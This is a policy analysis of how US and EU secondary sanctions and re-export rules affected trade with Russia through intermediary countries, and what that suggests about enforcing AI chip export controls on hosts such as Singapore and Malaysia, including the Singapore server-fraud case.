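President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), on 22 December 2023. It lets the US Treasury penalize a foreign financial institution on either of two grounds:

- The institution carried out or facilitated a significant transaction for someone under US sanctions for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors.
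- It carried out a significant transaction, or provided any service, involving Russia's military-industrial base. This includes helping to supply Russia with items that the Treasury specifies.

The lighter penalty restricts access to correspondent accounts, which banks hold with one another to make payments in foreign currencies. When a bank in Istanbul pays a Korean supplier in dollars, the money usually passes through accounts at American banks. The Treasury may forbid American banks to open such accounts for the offending institution, or require them to impose strict conditions. The heavier penalty freezes everything the institution owns under US jurisdiction.

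The order sets no dollar threshold for a "significant" transaction. It covers banks, insurers, currency traders, money-transfer firms and dealers in precious metals, and the Treasury can sanction them without warning. According to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), an institution can be sanctioned whether it acted "knowingly or unknowingly". A bank can't protect itself by showing that a customer lied about a shipment, so its safest course is to refuse anyone who might be selling to Russia.

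In June 2024 the Treasury widened the threat of secondary sanctions without a new order, by changing its definition of Russia's military-industrial base. The earlier definition covered certain sectors and people who helped supply certain military-related goods. The new one added everyone whose assets the United States had blocked under its main Russia sanctions order (Fernandez and Caballero 2024, *OFAC Expands Secondary Sanctions Targeting FFIs Transacting with Sanctioned Russian Persons*). The Treasury said it made the change because Russia had reoriented its whole economy towards the war (quoted in JD Supra).

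The new definition covered Sberbank and VTB, two of Russia's largest banks, and some of their branches in China, India and Hong Kong, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank. Before June, a foreign bank's sanctions risk depended mainly on the Russian customer's industry and the goods being traded. After the change, dealing with certain Russian banks could be enough to expose it to sanctions, unless a US licence covered the trade. The law firm Steptoe notes that the change was widely reported as a warning to China's smaller banks.

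The order remains available. In a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the president extended the national emergency on which it rests.

### Why banks were the pressure point

A bank has a reason to give up Russian business when

p × D > R

where p is the chance that the Treasury acts against it in a given year, D is what it would lose without access to dollars, and R is its yearly profit from Russian payments. Suppose a bank earns $5 million a year from these payments and would lose $1 billion without its dollar business. Refusing pays as soon as the chance of a penalty exceeds 0.5%. For a shell company with no dollar business to lose, D is close to zero, and even a near-certain listing may not deter it.

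According to the consultancy Protiviti, a bank that loses its correspondent accounts is effectively frozen out of the dollar market. A threat to one bank can also affect hundreds of traders, because most of them must pay their suppliers through a bank account. This is consistent with the finding by Chupilkin and colleagues that goods usually bought with letters of credit were rerouted less.

The United States had used this kind of pressure before. According to KSE (2025), a paper from the Kyiv School of Economics, European companies abandoned Iran when the United States threatened their access to the dollar, even though the EU still supported the 2015 nuclear deal. In early 2019 the EU set up a separate payment system, INSTEX, to preserve legal trade with Iran, but it failed. The threat of US sanctions also immediately affected European businesses involved in Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline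 from Russia to Germany.

The formula also implies that the threat should fail against a small regional bank with few dollar customers, because its D is low and Russian payments may be a large part of its income. Kyrgyz banks seem to fit this description, and the EU has repeatedly targeted them. Interfax (2026) names Tolubay and Eurasian Savings Bank as targets of EU bans. In *The EU Has Expanded Sanctions against Kyrgyzstan*, published in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Karimov (2026) names Keremet Bank, Capital Bank and EcoIslamicBank. Karimov also reports that the United States and the United Kingdom have sanctioned three banks operating in the country, and describes Kyrgyz indignation that the Europeans publish no evidence against the banks.

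Some banks change course after being listed. In April 2026 the EU removed five financial firms from its list because they had closed the loopholes and ended the trade. On the same day it listed four others that were still helping Russia. The removals are good evidence that pressure can change how a particular institution behaves, but the additions suggest that Russian customers could still find others.

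Bank pressure should work better against smuggled AI chips than against rented ones. A bank's compliance staff would probably examine the payment for a server order like the $120 million one Liu describes. A monthly cloud computing bill attracts less attention and usually comes without shipping documents.

### The contract clause against re-export

Four days before the US order, the EU adopted a rule that makes its exporters help enforce its sanctions on Russia. Since 20 March 2024, a European company that sells high priority goods and certain other sensitive items to most third countries has had to forbid the buyer by contract to re-export them to Russia or for use there. The contract must include adequate remedies for a breach, such as termination or a financial penalty. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. Sales to close partners, such as the United States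 and Japan, are exempt.

The national authority can punish a European exporter that leaves the clause out, but only the exporter can pursue a foreign buyer that breaks it, by cancelling orders or suing. Those threats matter to a Turkish distributor with a long-term contract for German machines. A company set up for a single delivery has no future orders to lose and may have no assets by the time the case reaches court.

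EU lawmakers strengthened and extended the approach in April 2026. European companies now have more protection when a third-country customer sues them for stopping supplies. Tanker sellers must also bar resale to Russia in their contracts, to keep the ships out of the fleet that carries Russian oil in breach of sanctions. A seller that carried out proper checks and acted in good faith is not liable for the buyer's later breach.

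Obligations on exporters work only as well as their home countries enforce them. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) warns of "forum-shopping", in which traders seek out the member states with the laxest enforcement. The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026) reports that the auditors blamed ambiguous law and inconsistent work by national customs authorities. The clause came into force just as foreign banks were refusing Russian payments, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

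### The ban on sales to a whole country

In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of a sensitive product to an entire third country. Freedom for Eurasia, a rights group, quotes the legal test as a "continuing and particularly high risk of being used for circumvention". The EU did not use the power for almost three years.

It did so for the first time on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. The ban covers two product codes: machining centres for metal, which can make precise weapons parts, and equipment for sending and receiving data, including network switches and routers. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports of high priority goods from the EU were nearly nine times their pre-war level, and Kyrgyz exports of these goods to Russia were thirteen times theirs. The Council also found that the Kyrgyz authorities had failed to adopt or enforce sufficient controls despite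 repeated requests.

The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the ban is based on the risk of the destination instead of the parties to a sale. Setting up a new shell company in Bishkek therefore doesn't get around it, but an honest Kyrgyz factory can't buy a German machining centre either. The Kyrgyz foreign ministry expressed regret and said it had been open and constructive with the EU, according to *Kyrgyzstan responds to EU sanctions against Kyrgyz companies* (Janob, 2026).

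Kyrgyzstan appears to have been the only country the EU had targeted in this way by late November 2026. Ismailov's account of the July package describes new listings of firms, a bank and crypto platforms, but no ban on a second country. The Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews reports in *The EU Is Preparing a "Blow" to Russia's Sanctions Evasion through Kyrgyzstan* (2026) that the Commission has since proposed to forbid European dealings with crypto providers registered in Kyrgyzstan. All 27 member states would have to agree.

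That unanimity requirement makes the tool slow to use. Hungary and Slovakia had held up the April package since February, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package*. The EU also chose a target with little power to retaliate. Kyrgyzstan matters far less to Russia's supply than China does, and the ban does not cover Kazakhstan, where most of the diverted network equipment goes. The Kyrgyz percentages are large partly because the trade was so small before the war.

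BIS's November 2026 warning to countries that tolerate chip evasion has a similar logic, since it too would penalize a country as a whole.

### Refused payments

Banks reacted to Executive Order 14114 within weeks. Re:Russia (2024), an analytical website, reports that payment difficulties appeared at the end of 2023 and became widespread early in 2024, when major banks in China, Turkey and elsewhere began to refuse transactions with Russian companies. By September OSW was also reporting refusals by banks in Armenia and Kazakhstan. Problems had reached yuan payments through the United Arab Emirates in late August, about two months after the Treasury widened its definition.

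Media reports suggested that most of the refused money went back to the importers, who then had to find another way to pay. OSW considered the scale of the refusals hard to estimate, and no reliable data series exists for the delays or intermediaries' commissions.

The refusals spread well beyond military goods. OSW found that the difficulties affected companies and products that were not under sanctions, with the most serious problems among importers of cars, electronics, clothing and Indian steel. This caution makes evasion harder because a smuggler can't rely on a harmless description of the goods. It also hampers legal trade, which a host government may resent.

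Switching currencies gave only partial protection. By late 2024 an estimated 81.9% of Russia's foreign trade, and 95% of its trade with China, was in roubles or the currencies of "friendly" countries, according to bne IntelliNews' *Economic warfare and the rise of Russia's shadow finance*. A yuan payment does not need an account in New York, but the Chinese bank that handles it may still have dollar business to lose. In OSW's account, direct yuan payments from Russia to China faced the most severe restrictions.

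Traders also found ways to avoid sending money across the border. Some used netting, in which an intermediary offsets debts against each other. For example, a Russian importer might owe a Chinese factory $1 million while a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company the same amount. The intermediary can settle both debts by having the refinery pay the factory in China and the importer pay the oil company in Russia. In April 2026 the EU banned dealings with operators it identifies as offering such services to evade sanctions. Other traders turned to cryptocurrency, including a rouble-linked token issued by a Kyrgyz company.

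### Trade before and after the bank order

Russian imports fell after December 2023, as expected if the bank order cut supply. Re:Russia describes high imports throughout 2023, a decline from the end of the year and a recovery from the middle of 2024. But the recovery began at about the time the Treasury widened the sanctions threat in June, which is hard to explain if bank pressure alone drove imports.

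Other changes in the same months may also have reduced imports. Re:Russia found that imports had broadly risen and fallen with the rouble, since a weaker rouble makes foreign goods more expensive. Russia's central bank had raised its key interest rate to 16% a week before the order, which made buying imports on credit more expensive. The EU's re-export clause took effect in March. Re:Russia treats the exchange rate and the refused payments as separate causes of the fall, which seems right because the refusals are well documented, but how much each contributed is unknown.

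The evidence for individual hubs is uneven:

- **Turkey.** Its banks were among the first to refuse payments. In 2024, however, the EU still exported 37% more tapered bearings to Turkey than in 2021, as OSW (2025) reports, with Germany the largest supplier. Tapered bearings reduce friction in vehicles and machinery. Turkish factories use them too, so the figure shows that supplies to a likely transit country remained high but does not prove re-export.
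- **The United Arab Emirates.** The payment problems of August 2024 are the clearest sign of an effect. Without product-level Emirati trade data, nobody outside can compare the flow of listed goods before and after the order.
- **Kazakhstan.** Banks refused payments, and the government has told the EU and the United States that it respects the sanctions. OSW notes that it also faces pressure from Moscow, its partner in the customs union. The remaining trade in network equipment suggests that the controls still have gaps.
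- **Kyrgyzstan.** The EU's figures for 2025 postdate both US bank measures and the re-export clause. Trade in listed goods was still many times its pre-war level, so these tools had clearly not closed the route.

The sharpest fall in sales to Russia after a bank warning was India's, in September 2024. But sales in August had been exceptionally high, so some fall was likely anyway. Malaysia's sales to Russia peaked in the same month and then stayed low for most of 2025, unlike Russia's total imports.

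Most of Russia's turn towards China clearly came before the December 2023 order, so bank pressure did not start it. Mainland China supplied 56.3% of Russia's high priority imports in 2023, about twice its pre-war share, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls*, which summarizes a Bruegel working paper. The share is now three-quarters, though these figures come from different datasets. The later increase fits the idea that traders in smaller hubs had more trouble with payments than Chinese suppliers did. China's overall trade with Russia has recovered from its 2025 dip, so banks' caution did not cause a lasting decline in that trade.

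### What happened to prices

A seller who risks sanctions, or who knows that the buyer has few alternatives, can charge more. Economists usually measure the price premium on goods sold to Russia as

premium = (price charged to Russia ÷ price charged to others) − 1

The KSE (2026) tracker calculates monthly prices per item and per kilogram for each high-priority product and caps extreme prices so that a few unusual shipments don't distort the result. It does not attribute the premium to any cause.

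*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that unit prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even in countries that had not joined the sanctions. For some countries, prices of unsanctioned goods rose too. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found much smaller increases in a broader average of Russian import prices. Fortune (2025) and The Moscow Times report further figures from Korhonen and Simola's research.

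| Source | Prices compared | Increase or premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, on Korhonen and Simola | Chinese sanctioned goods sold to Russia, 2021 and 2024 (median) | 87% |
| The Moscow Times, on Korhonen and Simola | Turkish sanctioned goods sold to Russia | 25–55% |
| KSE | Chinese high priority goods in 2025, Russia against other buyers | About 300% |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Russian imports on average, before freight | 9%, plus 3% for transport and insurance |

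Fortune contrasts the Chinese increase with an increase of only 9% for sanctioned goods from other countries, which is hard to reconcile with the Turkish figures. Press accounts differ on whether the 9% refers to other sellers or to China's sales to other buyers, so it is a weak basis for comparison.

Korhonen and Simola regard the price increases as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access to goods. Tapered roller bearings, for example, nearly quadrupled in price. Higher prices alone don't establish this, because war also raises demand for military goods. Russia's imports of dual-use products rose from $37.8 billion in 2021 to $52.9 billion in 2023, according to Emlinger and Lefebvre, and stronger demand probably accounts for part of that increase. If only demand had risen, though, Russia would normally have bought more units at higher prices. Instead, it bought fewer Chinese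 ball bearings while their unit price doubled, which points to restricted supply.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the bank order. The invasion, the export bans, the first listings and the payment crisis all happened between the 2021 and 2024 prices. The premium also includes the cost of freight, extra middlemen and payment agents, as well as sellers' profits.

### Less supply or dearer supply

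The best evidence that pressure cut supply comes from import quantities. But the 27% fall in imports of sanctioned products that Egorov and colleagues measured came before banks faced the new threat, so it mainly reflects the export bans. In a companion paper, Makarin, Nigmatulina and co-authors (2025) estimated that the threat of further sanctions reduced Russia's imports over 2022–23 by about a month and a half's worth. Trade fell many months before the restrictions began, and some trade that was never sanctioned also fell. These declines support the idea that companies respond to threats, but they don't measure what third-country banks did later.

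Some estimates of Russia's supply are less encouraging for the West. The Bruegel paper put imports of high priority goods at $12.5 billion in 2023, only 2% below the pre-war level. Funke and Wende (2025) also concluded that Russia had kept significant access through countries outside the sanctions. Their data stop in mid-2024 at the latest, too early to show the effect of the widened threat to banks. The Kyiv tracker, which probably understates the trade, shows a much deeper fall, and higher prices make the recovery in dollars look more complete than it was.

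In work covering the years to the end of 2025, the European Court of Auditors found that EU sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. Evasion remained a problem, and some measures against it worked better than others. The auditors also criticized the Commission for lacking clear criteria for judging the sanctions' economic impact.

On the alternative view, sanctions work mainly by raising costs. Lefebvre (2026), in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention*, argues that Russia still obtains key goods but pays more, waits longer and may receive lower quality. On this view, evasion is how sanctions do their damage, so its existence does not prove that they failed. Lefebvre and Emlinger had earlier found, however, that evasion did not explain the overall rise in Russian import prices, which they attributed mainly to exporters'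 higher margins. Even so, sellers can raise margins because Russia has fewer suppliers, so sanctions may push up the price of a Chinese bearing that never passed through a hub.

The evidence suggests that after 2023 secondary sanctions raised costs and pushed trade onto new routes, but did not lastingly cut overall supply. Some banks stopped handling the trade and some smaller routes closed, at least for a time. Higher costs can matter a great deal to an army that needs thousands of bearings every month, but they would matter less to a well-funded AI laboratory that needs one large shipment of servers and can spread the mark-up over several years of use.

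## What makes an intermediary country enforce another country's controls

Many banks outside the West refused Russian payments once those payments put their access to dollars at risk. A host government faces a similar choice about restricted chips, but it also has to consider local jobs, the cost of enforcement and how China might respond.

### An illustrative decision model

Suppose a government compares a year of enforcing US controls with a year of tolerating diversion. It enforces when

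p × L + W > I + E + T

- p is the chance that the United States catches and penalises a host that tolerates diversion.
- L is the chip supply and market access that the host would then lose.
- W is any reward for compliance, such as easier licensing.
- I is the host's income from diversion.
- E is the cost of enforcement, including inspectors and court cases.
- T is the damage the target country, here China, could do in retaliation.

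The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be 20%, L $4 billion and W $100 million, so the left side comes to $900 million. Let I be $300 million, E $50 million and T $400 million, which makes $750 million on the right. The host enforces, but changing a single term can reverse the decision:

| Change | Left side ($m) | Right side ($m) | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 750 | Enforce |
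| Chance of a penalty falls to 10% | 500 | 750 | Tolerate |
| Another supplier could replace half the lost chips and access | 500 | 750 | Tolerate |
| Reward disappears | 800 | 750 | Enforce |
| Income from diversion doubles | 900 | 1,050 | Tolerate |
| Cost of enforcement doubles | 900 | 800 | Enforce |
| Retaliation doubles | 900 | 1,150 | Tolerate |

Rewards can make up for weak detection. Even with only a 10% chance of a penalty, this host enforces if the reward exceeds $350 million.

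The formula assumes that a host that enforces is safe from punishment. If it still faces a 15% chance of a penalty, because some smugglers get through or the United States penalises the whole region, enforcement lowers the risk by only five percentage points. That is worth $200 million instead of $800 million, which gives the host little reason to enforce. The formula also treats a country as a single decision-maker. In practice, brokers earn the income from diversion while data-centre operators would lose supply, so the decision depends heavily on which group has more influence over ministers.

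### Which countries bust sanctions

In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early argues that profit explains most sanctions busting. He examined 96 episodes of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002 and distinguished countries that supported the target with aid from those that traded with it. Aid is expensive, so few governments gave it on a large scale, though the Soviet Union did so for Cuba, for political reasons. Trade brings in money, and private firms usually lead it while their governments protect them.

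Early found that the countries most likely to bust sanctions through trade had large, open economies, were close to the target and already did business with it. These traits all raise I in the model. A sanctioned country also saves money by buying from a few convenient hubs instead of looking for new partners all over the world.

US allies were far more likely than other countries to bust US sanctions. Early had reached a similar conclusion in *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies*, an article on 77 cases from 1950 to 1990. Early argues that this is because an alliance lets a government protect its traders without expecting much punishment, so p is low even when the trade is no secret. The course notes *Sanctions Enforcement* quote a later article in which Early concludes that the United States most easily wins support from the allies whose cooperation matters least.

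The United Arab Emirates' alliance with the United States was not enough to curb trade that evaded US sanctions on Iran. Dubai became Iran's main hub for avoiding those sanctions after 1979, and the trade accelerated after the UAE and the United States formed a military alliance in 1994. In the summer of 2012, traders were sending Iran gold as payment for natural gas. Turkish gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August, much of it carried in airline passengers' hand luggage. Emirati law allowed each visitor to bring in up to 50 kilograms, so the couriers broke no local rule. Early dates the first real success in curbing such trade to 2006–2013, after the United States changed its sanctions policies.

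*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Early, Cato Unbound, 2014) reports that US sanctions were 30% less likely to succeed in a year when the target had the support of a single trade-based sanctions buster. The figure does not carry over to chips, because most of those sanctions were meant to change a government's behaviour, while the chip controls are meant to keep goods away from a buyer. Targets that were likely to hold out anyway may also have attracted more trading partners, in which case the busters did not cause the whole difference.

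The research on Russia fits this account. Scheckenhofer and colleagues documented that military exports from countries friendly to Russia rose, which matches Early's finding that the target's allies bust sanctions too. Western-owned firms in Turkey showed restraint, which supports the account's emphasis on profit and loss.

Early is pessimistic about stopping the trade because when the United States closes one hub, others may replace it, and winning a hub's cooperation tends to be difficult and costly. But moving a trading company is much easier than moving a data centre, so this pessimism applies more to smuggled chips than to rented ones.

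### CoCom and the neutral countries

During the Cold War the United States persuaded several neutral countries to police re-exports. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. Its members, the United States and its main allies, agreed on common lists of goods without a treaty, and each enforced them under its own law.

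The members used two documents to keep track of goods they sold to one another. If a British company wanted to buy a controlled American computer, the process worked like this:

1. The buyer asked the British government for an import certificate. In return it promised to bring the computer into Britain and not to send it elsewhere without permission.
2. The American seller submitted the certificate with its application for an export licence.
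3. If the US licensing office wanted proof of arrival, British customs issued a delivery verification, which went back to Washington through the buyer and seller.

This made the buyer's own government, which could search premises and prosecute, responsible for the goods. But a delivery verification proved only that the computer had arrived, so a dishonest buyer could still re-export it a week later.

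Austria, Sweden and Switzerland stayed outside CoCom, and the United States put pressure on each differently. Under a 1951 US law known as the Battle Act, countries that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. This was a serious threat to Austria, which relied heavily on the Marshall Plan, the US programme for rebuilding Europe. Switzerland took no Marshall aid, but its industry needed American materials and equipment. In July 1951 Swiss and American officials reached the informal Hotz–Linder agreement, under which Switzerland would stop exporting the most sensitive goods to the East and keep exports of less sensitive ones near their usual level. Switzerland also issued its own import certificates. Sweden, which wanted American military technology, gave informal assurances as well.

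Informal arrangements helped because they let a neutral government cooperate without publicly joining the embargo, which gave Moscow less reason to retaliate. The same approach might suit a Southeast Asian government that wants to keep Chinese investment, although secret commitments are harder for others to check.

Smuggling cases brought new pressure in the 1980s. In late 1983 customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized parts of a VAX, an advanced American computer system, that a smuggler had routed through South Africa towards the Soviet Union. Austria and Sweden tightened their rules on re-exporting foreign technology in the mid-1980s. In 1985 the US Congress added a reward for countries outside CoCom that ran comparable controls, which could now receive the easier licensing available to members. US regulations later listed Austria, Sweden and Switzerland as "cooperating countries".

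Controlled goods still reached the Soviet bloc, sometimes from CoCom's own members, and nobody has a reliable total for what it obtained. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with milling machines and control equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The companies had misled their own governments about what the equipment could do, so a system for tracking goods between friendly countries did not help.

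The neutral countries are a closer precedent for AI chips than Kyrgyzstan is, because the United States controlled supplies they needed and could not easily replace. But their economies were tied mainly to the West. A host country in Southeast Asia has much more to lose by offending China than Switzerland had by offending the Soviet Union.

### How chips differ from the goods sent to Russia

Chips give the United States more leverage over supply, but China can retaliate more heavily than Russia could against most of its intermediaries.

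| Term in the model | Goods sent to Russia | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a penalty (p) | Many cheap parts pass through traders who can re-register | Servers are expensive and data centres stay in place, but rental leaves no customs record |
| Supply at risk (L) | Dozens of manufacturers, with Chinese substitutes for many goods | Largely one designer, whose products are under US law |
| Income from diversion (I) | Very large for a small economy such as Kyrgyzstan's | High per shipment, but small beside a legal data-centre industry |
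| Cost of enforcement (E) | Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan have no routine customs checks on the way to Russia | Inspectors can count servers, but auditing tenants takes more skill |
| Retaliation (T) | Russia can press neighbours that depend on its market | China is a major investor, customer and tenant |

AI chips have few suppliers, whereas no single company could have stopped the flow of bearings and microchips to Russia. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping machines with its chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Tanner's *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* attributes the news to a Financial Times report with three unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the report is right, one company's instruction could interrupt supply to four host countries within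 days. But a halt that treats careful and careless hosts alike has the same weakness as the regional penalty in the example above, because it gives a government a reason to enforce only if enforcement would bring the shipments back.

AI chips pack high value into a small volume. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that around 50,000 H100 chips would have cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. About 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips provide the same processing power, as do about 13,000 of its GB300s. With each new generation, smugglers therefore have less to hide, but inspectors also have fewer machines to count, and each missing machine matters more.

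A country trying to build a data-centre industry needs new chips and would lose heavily if the supply stopped. A data centre is expensive to build and impossible to hide in another jurisdiction, and its chips age quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total installed stock grows at the same rate, a host that receives no new chips will have 40% of its original share of world computing power after one year and 16% after two.

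If the United States stops supplying chips to a host country, the servers already there keep running and earning rent, so much of the host's loss arrives after a delay. A minister who expects to leave office in a year may give that loss little weight. The United States also loses its leverage if it cuts a host off completely and offers no way back, because the host then has no further supply to lose.

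**Investment from the targeted country.** Russia could offer its neighbours profitable trade and threaten their access to its market. Chinese companies also build data centres in host countries and rent capacity there. CSIS cites a forecast that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, would lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A host that turns such tenants away loses their rent even if the Chinese government does not retaliate. This makes rental harder to police than smuggling, which brings the host country little beyond a broker's commission.

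### Chinese chips as the hosts' alternative

Hosts under pressure might buy Chinese chips instead, which would reduce L. CSIS made a similar objection to the AI Diffusion Rule. It expected countries with restricted access to resent their dependence on Washington, and thought some might jointly develop AI systems that were less advanced but good enough for their needs. It warned of a gradual "drift away from U.S. control" rather than open rebellion.

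Malaysia may provide the first real test. In September 2026 its government was seriously evaluating Huawei hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 910C and notes that Malaysia had signed nothing. US officials had warned in 2025 that using this chip anywhere could violate US export rules. No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

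Huawei was also considering Ascend deployments in Latin America in June, Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. On 30 November it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers outside China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). But foreign customers can use a cloud service without any chips leaving China, so the launch is weak evidence that Huawei can equip data centres abroad.

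Huawei has few chips to spare. The 910C, the model Malaysia was considering, had sold out in China by late August (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026). In the autumn Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend production fell far short of domestic demand and that the company had no plans for a full overseas expansion (Huxiu, *Huawei's AI Chips: Not Enough to Sell*, 2026). Price quotes for the 950DT, a newer chip, had risen by 20–50% in two months, though The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) puts the increase at 60%. It also reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia.

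The shortage also affects Huawei's next generation of chips. Huawei had planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in one system but cut the number to 4,096, according to *China's Nvidia? Huawei Says AI Chip Will Launch Early*, from the Taiwanese outlet SETN. Experts cited in the article blame limited manufacturing capacity and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. US controls on chipmaking tools and memory contribute to both problems, so the restrictions that might push hosts towards Huawei also limit what Huawei can sell them.

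Huawei's chips still perform far worse than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculated that Huawei's 910C had about a third of the processing power of Nvidia's B200. They also described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek has since released tools that make it easier to run the same code on both companies' chips. Even so, Huawei counted only 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

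The objection also combines two different American goals, keeping computing power from China and preserving US sales and influence. If a host replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, it would have fewer US chips for anyone to divert or rent to Chinese companies. And as long as Chinese customers cannot get all the Ascend chips they want, every chip Huawei exports is one that a Chinese laboratory cannot use. The switch would seriously harm the second goal, because the United States would lose sales and influence while Huawei gained customers and developers.

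Huawei can probably still supply a few prominent government projects, especially since Beijing supports its exports. Such a project could meet some of a government's own needs, but it would not replace Nvidia across a commercial data-centre industry. It would also give the host bargaining power. *Malaysia Considers Huawei Chips for an AI Project* (Syzov, 2026) reports that the Trump administration began preparing a rival offer when Huawei competed to build a data centre for Egypt's government. Credible interest in Chinese chips may therefore raise W, the reward for staying with American ones, before it does much to reduce L.

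This balance depends on Huawei's production. Huawei plans to launch two Ascend 960 chips in 2027 and another generation in 2028. If its output catches up with Chinese demand, hosts will have a real second supplier, and a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips will be less effective.

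## How restricted chips have passed through intermediary countries to China

Most public information about the routes comes from indictments, customs data and press investigations, each of which covers only part of a route. In the best-known cases, a company outside China allegedly ordered servers, told the manufacturer it would use them itself, and then passed them on. Courts have yet to test most of these allegations.

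### From the order to the onward shipment

The manufacturer has the first chance to stop a diversion, because it knows how many servers a customer wants and can ask where they will run. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the buyer could not have stored or used the quantities it ordered, according to an extract from the indictment in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A compliance officer who compared the order with the customer's data-centre space could have noticed this. The $120 million order that Liu describes was big enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff. The inspection apparently did not stop the diversion, because Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its list of alleged diversions, which excludes attempts known to have failed.

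The buyer also has to declare who will use the servers. The supplier can check whether the declared user has premises, staff and customers, and BIS can do the same if the sale needs a licence. A false declaration can be a crime in the country where it is made, even if that country has no chip controls of its own. Singapore's prosecutors have based their case on alleged false declarations of this kind.

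The declared user is often an intermediary company that resells the servers. Authorities in the country where it is registered can demand its ownership records, and its bank can question payments that don't fit its business. BIS can put the company on the Entity List, but usually only after it has come under suspicion.

After delivery, someone has to make it look as if the servers are where the buyer said they would be. Prosecutors allege that a contractor in the Super Micro case helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 and lied to a US Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones. By then, according to the indictment, the real servers had gone to China. A more thorough inspection could have exposed the scheme and blocked later orders, but it would not have kept those servers out of China.

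Customs officers in the intermediary country have the last chance to stop the onward shipment. Sometimes two countries share that responsibility. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs reports in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that companies bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the goods entering the Singapore market. Singapore could check the declarations, but only Malaysia could stop the servers from leaving Malaysia. Sellers in China face little risk once the chips arrive, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there, according to Epoch AI.

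### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore charged three people in February 2025 after an investigation that began with an anonymous tip (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). Police went on to investigate 22 people and companies (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). By 13 November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies.

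Three of the accused were senior officers of the Aperia group, a Singapore technology business. The main allegation in the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) is that between November 2023 and February 2025 they told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth defendant, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others. Epoch AI attributes about $250 million of servers to Aperia and $140 million to the fourth defendant, a total of $390 million.

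The November charges concern what happened to some of the servers after Aperia bought them. The fifth defendant held senior posts at two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were proceeds of fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that his 41 charges relate to alleged money laundering by the two companies. If each server held eight chips, they contained about 7,300 in total, or roughly three-quarters of the 10,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Aperia.

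The charges also give a rough idea of the profits. Police froze a house worth S$55 million and allege that about S$38 million (roughly US$29 million) of the money used to buy it came from crime. That is about 12% of the value of the servers attributed to Aperia. The intermediary's margin may have been higher, because this figure covers only one asset.

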